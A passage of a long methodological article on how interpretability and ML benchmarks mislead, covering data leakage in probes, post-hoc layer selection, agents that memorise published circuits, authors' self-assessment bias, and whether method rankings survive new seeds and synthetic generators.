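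A builder could relax InterpBench's strictness loss so that it ignores effects below a limit, and then raise the limit in steps. Components outside the planted circuit would begin to contribute a little, as they may in real models. The circuit would explain less of the network's behaviour at each step, so the builder would need to report how much of that behaviour the circuit still reproduces alone.

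## How does the answer leak into the evaluation?

Even a realistic testbed gives misleading scores if information about the answer reaches the method. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts, created by how researchers collected, sampled or preprocessed the data. The relationship is absent from the cases the scientific claim is about, so the model looks better than it is.

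*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) collects reviews that found leakage in sciences that use machine learning for prediction. Its 2022 preprint listed 20 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 329 affected papers. The journal version lists 22 reviews but only 294 papers. The drop probably reflects stricter counting, since one radiology review is credited with 62 affected papers in the preprint but only 16 in the project's running list. By May 2024 that list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. The totals show that leakage is widespread, but they can't show what share of papers it affects, because the reviews aren't a representative sample and most of them checked only the papers' text, not their code.

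### Eight kinds of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight kinds. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart. Researchers may have no test set, preprocess all the data together (for example, by filling in missing values before splitting), use all the data to choose predictors, or leave duplicates in both the training and test sets.

Another kind of leak is an illegitimate predictor, one that a user wouldn't have or that makes the task trivial. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.

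In the remaining three, the test data don't represent the population of interest. The test data may be older than the training data, so the model has learned from events later than those it is tested on. The same patients may appear in the training and test sets, although the claim is about new patients. Or the test set may be a biased sample, as when a study of autism diagnosis excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

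Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can matter. They found 12 papers that had a test set and shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older method, and those same four contained leakage. One filled in missing values using training and test data together, two incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one used predictors that were proxies for civil war. After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers, and in the fourth their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

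Logistic regression had benefited from the leakage too, but the complex models could exploit it more easily. Leakage can therefore change which method looks best, and more flexible interpretability methods may benefit in the same way. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. They want researchers to answer a set of questions about how they separated their data, although readers can't verify the answers without the code.

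Each kind has a counterpart in interpretability, though only some are demonstrated:

| Kind of leakage | Counterpart in interpretability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a circuit on the prompts used to find it | Plausible |
| Joint preprocessing | Centring or compressing all activations before splitting them | Plausible |
| Joint selection | Choosing a layer, threshold or latent by its test score | Size of the effect shown for layers |
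| Duplicates | Near-identical prompts on both sides of the split | Demonstrated |
| Illegitimate predictor | Wording that gives away the label, or the true dictionary size and L0 | Demonstrated |
| Test data older than training data | Testing an agent on a circuit published before its training | Demonstrated |
| Related examples | The same names or sentence templates in both sets | Plausible |
| Unrepresentative test set | Testing only on inputs that the model answers correctly | Common by design |

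### Twins and giveaways in probe data

Probes learn from labelled examples, so the usual forms of leakage apply to them. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) documents several in one project. Yen asked a language model to split biographies into single claims and studied cases where the model replaced a stated fact with its own belief. To detect these cases, Yen trained linear probes on an existing dataset in which every example has two versions, one where the text agrees with the expected answer and one where a swapped name contradicts it.

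A random split of this dataset often puts one version of an example in the training set and the other in the test set. The two are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a probe that has learned the training version tends to misclassify the other. At layer 8, test accuracy was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen kept both versions of each example on the same side of the split, accuracy was 0.56.

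This leak lowered the score, but duplicates that share a label would raise it. If an arithmetic dataset contains each sum in six wordings, for example, all six should be on the same side of the split.

In Yen's data, the type of biography also leaked the answer. Some biographies had an altered year, while others were deliberately vague. Of the 67 claims in which the model overrode the text, 62 came from biographies with an altered year. Of the 158 in which it added a detail the text didn't mention, 157 came from vague ones. A detector that used only the type of biography would therefore separate overrides from additions with an AUC of 0.96. Because of this, Yen rejects the comparison as unusable, although one of Yen's probes scored 0.84 on it. Yen instead compares 108 claims that restored the true year with 62 that copied the false one, all from altered biographies.

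### What random labels can detect

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task, an early safeguard for probes. The researcher gives each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs, and trains the probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned them, so a probe that does well must be memorising words. The probe's accuracy on the real task is informative only to the extent that it exceeds its accuracy on the control task.

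A simpler control is to shuffle the labels of individual examples. *The Model's Tell* (2026) does this for probes that detect attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. With shuffled labels, the AUC stayed near 0.50, which is chance level, and the paper concludes that the scores with the correct labels don't come from memorised examples or a contaminated evaluation.

That conclusion is too broad. Shuffling the labels would expose a researcher who tried many probes and kept the one with the best test score, because the winner would beat chance even on random labels. But shuffling also gives near-duplicates unrelated labels and breaks any link between wording and label, so both leaks would disappear from the control while remaining in the real experiment. The control can detect duplicates only if all copies of an example get the same random label, as repeated words do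 in Hewitt and Liang's version.

Wording that gives away the answer needs a separate check. Yen tested whether the probe could tell altered biographies from vague ones using only claims that were faithful to the text, and at layer 19 it did so with an AUC of 0.86. This weakens the evidence from the 0.91 it scored at the same layer for separating restored years from copied ones, because the probe may have been responding partly to the kind of text.

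### Choosing the layer after seeing the scores

Yen's results also show how much the choice of layer can matter. On the comparison of restored and copied years, the AUC ranged from 0.28 to 0.98 across 21 layers. Layer 20, which did best on held-out data from the original training dataset, scored 0.63. Layer 28 scored 0.98, and a researcher who chose the layer after seeing these scores could have reported only that figure.

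Correcting for the number of layers tried makes such a choice less misleading. Yen compared each layer's score with those of 2,000 random directions. Layer 28's score remained significant after correction when the random directions were spread evenly, but not when they had the same covariance as the activations being tested. In another comparison, layer 18's p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.93 after correction.

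Suppose 20 layers each have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent. With 50 test prompts, the highest-scoring layer would score about 90% on average by luck. With 1,000 prompts, it would score about 82%. The effect is usually smaller in practice because layers tend to fail on the same prompts, but small test sets are common.

Nested selection avoids this problem. The researcher chooses the layer on a validation set and scores it once on the test set. If there are too few examples for three separate sets, she can hold out a fifth of the data, choose the layer by cross-validation on the rest, and score that layer on the held-out fifth. She repeats this for each fifth and averages the scores. The chosen layer may differ between rounds, so the average describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

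*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a validation set for each task and reports both the best layer's score and the average over layers. The two scores can favour different methods. In one test, the methods had to locate where Gemma-2-2B stores its answer to an easy science question. A method that learns new directions averaged 88% and reached 94% at its best layer, while one that selects existing coordinates averaged 82% but reached 99%. The average matters more unless the user can find the right layer without the test set.

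### Circuits and private test sets

If researchers score a circuit on the prompts they used to find it, connections that matter only for those prompts may inflate the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that recalculated connection scores on different samples of the same task. Some connections seemed to help the model on one sample and hurt it on another, which suggests that such inflation could happen. The team filtered out these unstable connections as part of a method that slightly improved on the best earlier results in several cases. Scoring the same circuit on its discovery prompts and on new ones would measure the inflation directly.

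Circuit methods also need a threshold for how many connections to keep. MIB avoids choosing one by scoring each method over many circuit sizes. For a circuit $C$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component knocked out. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the whole network. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the score is

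$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

and 0 is best. MIB approximates the integral at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. On the IOI task in GPT-2, randomly scored connections have a CMD of 0.75.

Information about the evaluation can still reach a method through the way it knocks components out. MIB replaces activations with their values on a contrasting prompt. On this task in GPT-2, EAP, the gradient-based method from the InterpBench comparison, had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the same replacements, but 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the first version is closer to the test. On a network trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the version with average activations identified the true connections slightly better, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.73. This is one small network, and the best method on it did use contrasting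 prompts, but the result suggests that part of the large lead on GPT-2 comes from matching the test.

Whether the match counts as leakage depends on the claim. Contrasting prompts partly define the task, so using the same kind in discovery and testing is legitimate if the claim is only about that contrast. Similarly, MIB's tests of where models store variables use only inputs the model answers correctly, which is legitimate if the claim is only about how the model gets those answers right. The results provide little evidence about its mistakes.

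MIB also has a private test set for most tasks. Users upload their circuits, or the functions they use to extract variables, and the organisers' system scores them. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data, so a circuit that works only for particular names should score worse on it. Arad and colleagues used the private sets for all the circuit results in the 2025 competition, which compared eight submitted methods with earlier ones.

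A private set prevents people from tuning on its examples, but each published score still gives them a little feedback, which they could exploit by submitting repeatedly. The risk is greater for small sets, such as the 50 private questions in MIB's simplest multiple-choice task. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend secret test sets run by third parties, but warn that a field using them can come to focus on a single score.

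Builders of artificial testbeds can easily produce private data. For a benchmark of sampled activations, they could draw a new set of planted directions for every evaluation so that nobody could reuse the old answers. But the number of features and their frequencies would stay the same unless the builders changed them too.

### When the method knows the generator's settings

Those settings can themselves be leaked information. Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the true number of features and the true L0, as did Simon, Adams and Zou in their study of outliers. Kapoor and Narayanan judge a predictor by whether it would legitimately be available in use. These settings fail that test, because no user of a real language model knows them.

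Such oracle settings are useful for showing failure. BatchTopK recovered almost none of Korznikov and colleagues' equally frequent features even with the true size and L0, so a wrong guess about either can't explain the result. This argument assumes that the true settings are also favourable. That seems likely for L0, because a lower value produced mixed latents in the experiments on correlated features, but it is less clear for size. An SAE with more latents than there are features has more chances to find each feature, and the surplus latents may do little harm. Researchers should therefore also try larger SAEs before concluding that an SAE fails even with favourable settings.

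Success with oracle settings, such as TopK's near-perfect recovery of the same features, shows only that a method can find the answer when someone supplies the right numbers. A user might not be able to choose those numbers, and slightly wrong ones might not work. In one of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, setting L0 only slightly too low was enough to mix the features.

A fairer test would choose the settings by a rule that doesn't use the planted features, such as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure of overlap between latents. Researchers could report recovery at both these settings and the true ones, since the difference would measure how much the method depends on knowledge that a user lacks. They could also plot recovery over a range of sizes and L0 values, because a method that works only in a narrow range will be hard to use on a language model.

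A test can also supply part of the answer by limiting where methods search. For the IOI task in GPT-2, MIB's tests of stored variables cover only the attention heads that an earlier study identified. The results can show which method best describes variables once their location is known, but not which method would find that location.

### Agents that remember the published answer

A language-model agent can already know the answer before the evaluation starts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains what the components of a circuit do. They gave it the components of six published circuits, let it run experiments, and compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with human researchers.

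The researchers then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments. It listed specific heads by layer and number, and their roles. GPT-5, which judged the agent's explanations, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit.

Nothing in the agent's work had made this obvious. It never said it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terminology, and its answers were imperfect. Claude could also guess plausible mechanisms for circuits it didn't seem to remember, which is easier here because the literature covers only a few well-known behaviours.

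To test whether the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones:

$$(1 - \alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

Accuracy fell substantially when $\alpha$ was above 0.7 but changed little below that. The fall shows that the agent used the experiments, but the agent may also have relied on memory. An agent that remembered the possible roles and used experiments to match them to heads would also do worse with noisy results. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the stability at lower noise could come from memory or from structure still visible through the noise.

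Renumbering the heads would be a more direct test. The order of the heads within a layer doesn't affect the computation, so a researcher can shuffle them without changing the model's behaviour. An agent reciting the published list would then assign roles to the wrong heads, though it could still benefit from knowing which roles to expect.

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On the IOI circuit in GPT-2, the published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. The score removes the dependence on human judgement but not the problem of memory, because an agent that repeated the published grouping from memory would also score 0.21.

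Using unfamiliar circuits is a better protection. Khan and colleagues chose InterpBench's small algorithmic tasks for their benchmark partly for this reason, and left out its two IOI models because an agent might remember the published circuit. The protection may weaken over time, since the programs are public and later models may train on them. Some tasks are also easy to guess. The benchmark shows the agent five examples of inputs and outputs, which may be enough to recognise a program that sorts or counts and to infer what its components must do. Giving the same agent the examples and the list of components, but no access to the network, would show how much it can guess. This test would still be needed with programs written after the agent's training ended, which would only rule out memory.

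## What happens when a method's authors build the benchmark?

Researchers who develop a new method usually have to test it themselves. Referees and journals ask for a comparison with existing methods, and the researchers choose the data, the competing methods and the metrics. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) wrote in *The self-assessment trap* that this forces researchers in computational biology to be "judge, jury and executioner".

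Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods. None presented its method as good but not the best. Most papers that claimed the best performance used only one or two performance measures. When a paper used more than two, its method usually failed to come first on all of them. Norel and colleagues think this bias often comes from reporting only the niche in which a method excels. They say authors can do this inadvertently, although in some cases authors hid information or cut corners. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* recommends using several criteria because usually no method performs best on all of them.

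A Simply Statistics blog post with the same title, *The self-assessment trap* (2011), describes a genomics meeting with several talks on matching short pieces of DNA to a reference genome. Each speaker showed a table with their own method first and an older program, Bowtie, second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best.

### How honest authors come out ahead

Selective publication alone can produce this pattern. Suppose 100 teams each invent a method exactly as good as the current standard and run one fair comparison against it. About 50 will win by luck. If only those 50 teams publish, every published method wins in its own paper but wins only about half the time in later tests.

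Authors also know their own method better than its rivals. They have usually spent months adjusting the settings that matter, but may leave a rival method at its default settings. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, add that authors will probably look for a bug when their own method does badly, but may accept a bad result from someone else's. Authors also naturally test the cases they had in mind when they designed the method.

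### What later comparisons find

Buchka and colleagues measured how much worse new methods do when other people test them. They studied methods for cleaning up raw data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. In 27 papers, they looked for pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in a later paper whose authors had developed neither. The later paper could introduce a third method, because its authors would still have no obvious reason to favour either of the first two. The table shows how often the newer method won, with a tie counted as half a win.

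| Unit of comparison | Paper introducing the newer method | Later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers (19 pairs) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Separate analyses within papers (28 pairs) | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

The newer methods still did better in the later papers, which suggests that the field had made progress. But the papers that introduced these methods exaggerated that progress. Progress can't explain the gap between the two columns, because both compare the same pairs of methods.

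The size of the gap is less certain. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced which methods. They couldn't calculate confidence intervals, because many comparisons share a paper or a method. In the whole-paper rates, each pair counts once in the first column but once per later paper in the second, so a few popular pairs could have a large influence on the second.

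### Exchanging the tests

For each of two tasks, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, took two methods and ran each one through the test that the other's authors had designed. In the first task, PINSPlus and NEMO group cancer patients by molecular data, and a good grouping separates patients who differ in survival. In the second, SFMEB and MBCdeg are used to find genes that are more active under one condition than another, and their authors mainly tested them on simulated data.

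| Method | In its own authors' test | In the other authors' test |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly first, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 datasets | Among the three worst on the number of such datasets |
| NEMO | First or joint first on the number of datasets with significant results | Still first, with 16 of 34 |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
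| MBCdeg | Good when at most 45% of genes differed, but with some failures above that | Last in 10 of 15 settings |

To find out what had caused the changes, Nießl and colleagues swapped the data, the rival methods and the scores separately, and found that the data mattered most. This was surprising for the cancer methods, because both teams had used the same public source, and all ten of the NEMO team's cancer types were among the PINSPlus team's 34. On the PINSPlus team's version of the data, PINSPlus had found significant survival differences in nine of those ten. Nießl and colleagues attribute the change mainly to how the two teams had prepared the data. For one type of measurement, for example, the NEMO team kept the 5,000 most variable, while the PINSPlus team kept up to about 375,000.

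A lower score on someone else's test doesn't necessarily mean the original claim was exaggerated. SFMEB's main strength is that it doesn't need normalisation, a preparatory step that can go wrong. Its authors simulated data that is hard to normalise, but the other team's simulations could not reveal this advantage. Nießl and colleagues also knew the methods less well than the methods' authors did, and kept the original settings on the new data. They found an error in the SFMEB paper's code that had inflated some of the rivals' scores, and correcting it increased SFMEB's lead.

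NEMO was the only method that held up, and the only one whose authors had largely settled their test in advance. They had published a comparison of existing methods a year earlier and added NEMO's results to it. One method can't establish that settling the test in advance made the difference, but this is the result one would expect if it did.

### Making a useless method win

Neither study could observe the authors making their choices. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) made such choices themselves, to favour a method they had invented for the purpose and expected to have no advantage. The method, AINET, predicts yes-or-no outcomes. It is a variant of the elastic net, a regression method that penalises large coefficients. AINET adjusts the penalty on each variable according to that variable's importance in a random forest, another common prediction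 method.

They first registered a plan to compare AINET with four established methods in 128 simulated scenarios. Under this plan, its predictions were practically as good as the ordinary elastic net's and no better than those of logistic regression. They then made three changes:

1. They altered the generator so that only a few variables affected the outcome and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression when the data contained few positive outcomes per variable.
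2. They dropped the ordinary elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still had little or no advantage over it.
3. They reported only the scenarios with few positive outcomes per variable.

After these changes, AINET looked like an improvement on well-established methods. Pawel and colleagues show that each change would have been easy to justify in a paper. The remaining rivals still included a simpler method, a more flexible one and a comparable one. Journals want concise results, and the authors could have presented AINET as a method for data with many variables. A reader who saw only the final comparison couldn't have known about the registered plan. The experiment shows that three ordinary decisions can be enough to make a method look like an improvement, though not how often researchers make such decisions.

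### Who builds the tests in interpretability?

No one seems to have published a count of how often new interpretability methods win in their authors' own tests, so it is unclear whether the bias is as large as in bioinformatics. Researchers could count this for SAEs, because later papers often compare the same few types.

Researchers who propose a new type of SAE can test it on synthetic data they designed themselves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that nearly all work on new SAE types includes experiments on synthetic data. They describe these testbeds as "bespoke" and too small, unrealistic and unstandardised to compare SAE types. Some have fewer than ten independent features, and others were built for a single paper on hierarchy or correlation. Their examples include the papers that introduced Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs, and their own work on absorption, hedging and L0.

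These tests have a legitimate purpose. A team that designs an SAE for hierarchical features needs hierarchical data to see whether the idea works, and SpaDE's test on separated clusters had the same purpose. But such a test doesn't show how the new SAE compares with older types on data without the intended structure, or whether an older type would have matched it with better settings.

SynthSAEBench offers a common standard, and its builders did not rank a method of their own in its main comparison, which covers five types of SAE that other groups introduced. However, Chanin also co-wrote the papers on absorption and hedging, and the benchmark includes the hierarchy and correlation that cause both problems. Chanin later used the benchmark as one of three checks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of other SAE metrics.

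This overlap is useful because researchers who have studied a failure know what produces it and what could distort a comparison. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the sparsity penalty during training until the SAE reaches a chosen L0, so that different types of SAE can be compared at the same sparsity.

But the benchmark can't show whether absorption and hedging are the most important failures in language models. An SAE may score well by reducing them but gain nothing by solving a problem the builders left out. For example, the constant offset in SynthSAEBench has a length of only 0.5, while an average activation has a length of 28, so setting the SAE's bias before training, which helped a lot on data with a large offset, would probably make little difference there. The toolkit lets users change any part of the generator, so someone with different interests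 could add the missing conditions.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to let someone else choose the generator. A team with a new SAE could test it on the synthetic data from rival papers, as Nießl and colleagues did in their exchange. This requires working public code, which most of the papers they considered did not provide, though they stopped searching once they had two suitable papers for each task. A poor result can also be hard to interpret if the method was not meant for the other team's kind of data. Authors could reduce this problem by stating beforehand which kinds of data their method is for.

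In a public competition, the organisers fix the test and developers submit their methods, so experts in each method still run it. The organisers can also keep the test set private, as MIB's do. Simply Statistics gives the DREAM challenges in biology as an example, but warns that building shared comparisons is a lot of work. But organisers have preferences too, and a competition gives one group's preferences more influence.

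Neutral comparison studies, by authors who didn't develop any of the methods, remove the obvious incentive to favor one's own method, but neutrality is hard to verify. The review *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* judged neutrality partly by whether a study's title announced a comparison without naming a specific method, which is easy to check but doesn't reveal private preferences. Neutral authors may also use some methods badly, though Nießl and colleagues argue that results from non-experts may be more important than results from experts, because most users aren't experts either. In a small field like interpretability, few people may understand SAEs well enough to build a good test and have no stake in the result.

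Authors who run their own tests can register the data, competing methods and metrics in advance. This takes time, and Pawel and colleagues acknowledge that it may reduce the chance of publication. Unforeseen problems may also force changes, which authors can record in dated amendments. But registration is easy to evade in simulation studies, because a researcher can run the experiment first and register the successful version afterwards. This would be quick on SynthSAEBench, where training an SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Registration also doesn't stop authors from choosing a test that favours their method. Pawel and colleagues recommend registration for transparency, but say that its effectiveness in simulation studies is unknown.

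Equal tuning budgets address the advantage authors gain from tuning their own method for longer. The settings chosen for rival methods also matter. Both cancer papers compared their method with one called SNF, but one team let SNF form at most 5 groups of patients while the other allowed up to 15, and several other settings differed too. Nießl and colleagues found that the two versions of SNF differed considerably in performance, though neither was consistently better.

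For SAEs, an equal budget could mean trying 20 configurations for each of five types, with five random seeds per configuration. On SynthSAEBench, those 500 training runs would take 125 to 167 hours on one processor, and on a large language model they would need far more compute. Equal numbers of trials aren't entirely fair either. A type with many settings to tune needs more trials than a type with one, and its authors already know from development which configurations are worth trying. Authors could at least report how many configurations they tried for each type, including during development, so that readers can see how much the tuning differed.

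Blinding takes much less work. A researcher can hide the methods' names until all decisions about the analysis are final. The protection isn't complete, because an experienced researcher might recognise a TopK SAE from its constant number of active latents.

Reviewers can also ask authors to look for conditions where their method should do worse, as Pawel and colleagues recommend. For an SAE designed for hierarchical features, these could include independent features or a dictionary that is too small. The experiments would take little effort on synthetic data, but authors will be reluctant to report failures if reviewers treat them as a reason for rejection.

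## Does the ranking of methods survive a different generator?

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose between methods, so the order of the scores matters more than their size. They don't expect an SAE with an F1 of 0.88 on synthetic activations to match that score on a language model. A drop of a third for every type of SAE would still leave the best type ranked first. But if the order changed on the language model, researchers could choose the wrong type even though its score on synthetic activations was accurate.

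Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. One ranks $n$ methods on each test, takes the difference $d_i$ between each method's two ranks, and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and close to 0 on average for unrelated ones. For five methods, the formula simplifies to $1 - \sum d_i^2 / 20$. The table ranks five imaginary methods on an original generator and on three others.

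| | A | B | C | D | E | $\sum d_i^2$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| First alternative | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Second alternative | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Third alternative | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 0 |

The first two alternative generators give rankings with the same correlation to the original, but only the second changes which method comes first. On the third, the correlation is zero, although four of the five methods keep their order relative to each other. It therefore helps to report which methods moved as well as $\rho$. With few methods, a high correlation can also arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, eight have a correlation of 0.8 or more with the original, so two unrelated rankings would reach that level about 7% of the time.

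### A new seed

If an order changes with the random seed, there is little point in asking whether it survives a new generator. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines this for SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests on language models. Some of its tests resemble ones described earlier, such as sparse probing and automated interpretability scores. Two others need an explanation:

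- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. It removes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, and subtracts the average accuracy loss of the other probes from that probe's loss.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe for profession on data where profession and gender always coincide. It then removes the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

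Chanin measured the noise in the tests by running each one five times, with different seeds, on a single public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of $s$, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The multiplier is $\sqrt{2}$, because both scores are noisy, times 2.78, which allows for estimating $s$ from only five runs.

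| Test | Average score | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high as the first for a single comparison to show a real difference. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing is far more precise. These thresholds come from one SAE, and the noise on other SAEs differed by a factor of up to about two.

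TPP and SCR can also get worse as an SAE trains. Chanin followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. TPP fell for all four with 50 or more latents removed, but rose for all four with ten or fewer removed. SCR fell for two of the four even at its usual setting of ten. Chanin treats a falling score as a sign of a bad test, since training should improve an SAE. But longer training can also increase absorption, so a falling score could instead mean the SAE got worse. Comparisons with planted features give a separate reason to distrust SCR, and some reason to distrust TPP.

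The thresholds in the table don't account for randomness in training. To measure that, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each. The versions differed only in how many smaller groups of latents had to reconstruct the input at each training step. On nine of 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, each seed produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would give three different ones 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of 34 scores, so the count is no evidence of anything beyond chance. Still, on those nine scores, a researcher who trained each version once and reported the best would have named a different winner with each seed.

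A stricter analysis compared the differences between versions with the variation across random seeds and points in training. Only seven scores clearly distinguished the versions. Four were basic statistics such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire, two came from the large version of sparse probing, and one came from a causal editing test.

The four versions ranked in the same order by reconstruction error for every seed. Their ranking by TPP with 500 latents removed was nearly as consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 between seeds, even though that score fell during training. A ranking can therefore be stable across seeds without reflecting quality.

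The scores also disagreed with each other. When Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at two levels of sparsity, the average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44, but for the four similar Matryoshka versions it was 0.08. Sparse probing with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with sparse probing with ten. SAEBench can apparently separate very different SAEs, but most new SAE designs are small changes to old ones.

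### Testing the tests on planted features

Chanin next adapted three of the tests to SynthSAEBench, where the correct ranking of SAEs is known. He trained 35 SAEs of five types and compared each test's ranking with the ranking by MCC, which measures how well an SAE matches the planted directions one to one. He also built a perfect SAE from 4,096 planted features.

Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its rank correlation with MCC was 0.87 when the concept was a combination of features and 0.49 when it was a single feature. Nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features, so there was little difference to rank. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500. Even with ten removed, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP's correlation at ten was −0.03.

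These conclusions also depend on the generator. Chanin repeated the comparison on three variants of SynthSAEBench. The correlation for SCR was 0.30 when features fired half as often, −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often, and 0.90 when they varied much more in strength. The correlation for TPP was much higher on all three variants (0.65 to 0.77) than on the original (0.18 when calculated the same way).

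However, each variant had only five trained SAEs and one seed. The TPP figures also include the perfect SAE and three deliberately broken ones, which are easy to rank. These make up four of the nine SAEs on the variants but only four of 39 on the original, so some of TPP's improvement may come from them. The case against SCR is stronger, because a test that ranks a perfect SAE below imperfect ones has a problem on any generator. TPP's near-zero correlation may be due as much to one synthetic dataset as to the test.

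### Random graphs and chains

In causal discovery, changing only the shape of the graphs can reverse a ranking. Kugler and colleagues compared two methods on linear data with non-Gaussian noise, using 50 variables and 1,000 samples. DirectLiNGAM uses the non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of each arrow. It regresses the other variables on each candidate, looks for a candidate that is independent of the residuals, puts it first in the causal order, and repeats. FLOP searches for the order and graph that best fit the correlations, with a penalty for extra arrows. Because it infers direction only from the correlations, it returns a Markov equivalence class, from which the researchers drew one graph at random.

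On Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average of four parents per variable, FLOP made fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM, although only DirectLiNGAM was designed for this kind of noise. These random graphs contain many colliders, so their equivalence classes are small and few arrows depend on the random draw.

The ranking of methods reversed on chains without colliders. In such a chain, every arrow points away from a single starting variable. Any of the 50 variables could be the start, so the equivalence class contains 50 graphs. FLOP found the right links but had to guess the start, so it reversed every arrow between its guess and the true start. If the true start is at one end, a random guess reverses half of the 49 arrows on average.

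Other settings change the comparison too. FLOP deteriorated quickly as the graphs became denser, while DirectLiNGAM stayed fairly stable. DirectLiNGAM failed as the noise approached a Gaussian distribution, but this didn't affect FLOP. All these changes follow from how the two methods work, so a user who knows roughly what her system looks like can tell which result applies to her, though she wouldn't know to check if the published ranking covered only random graphs.

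### Drawing many generators

Similar reversals occur in treatment-effect estimation, which asks how much an intervention, such as a drug, changes an outcome. *CausalProfiler* (Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Curth and colleagues as showing that even minor changes to a generator can greatly alter the ranking of methods. It responds with a program that uses many causal models as generators, drawn at random from a "space of interest". The user defines this space by setting such things as the number of variables, the form of the equations and the sample size. The program then produces data from each model and calculates the correct answers.

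They demonstrated it on four neural methods that estimate average treatment effects. For each space, they drew 500 causal models and asked five questions about each model. The table shows the mean squared errors.

| Method | Linear equations | Neural-network equations | Same, larger graphs | Same, larger graphs, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCM | 0.1530 | 0.0276 | 0.0267 | 0.0777 |
| VACA | 0.4209 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0103 |
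| NCM | 0.4618 | 0.0111 | 0.0101 | 0.0097 |
| CausalNF | 0.4625 | 0.0160 | 0.0159 | 0.0359 |

(The first three columns used 1,000 samples.)

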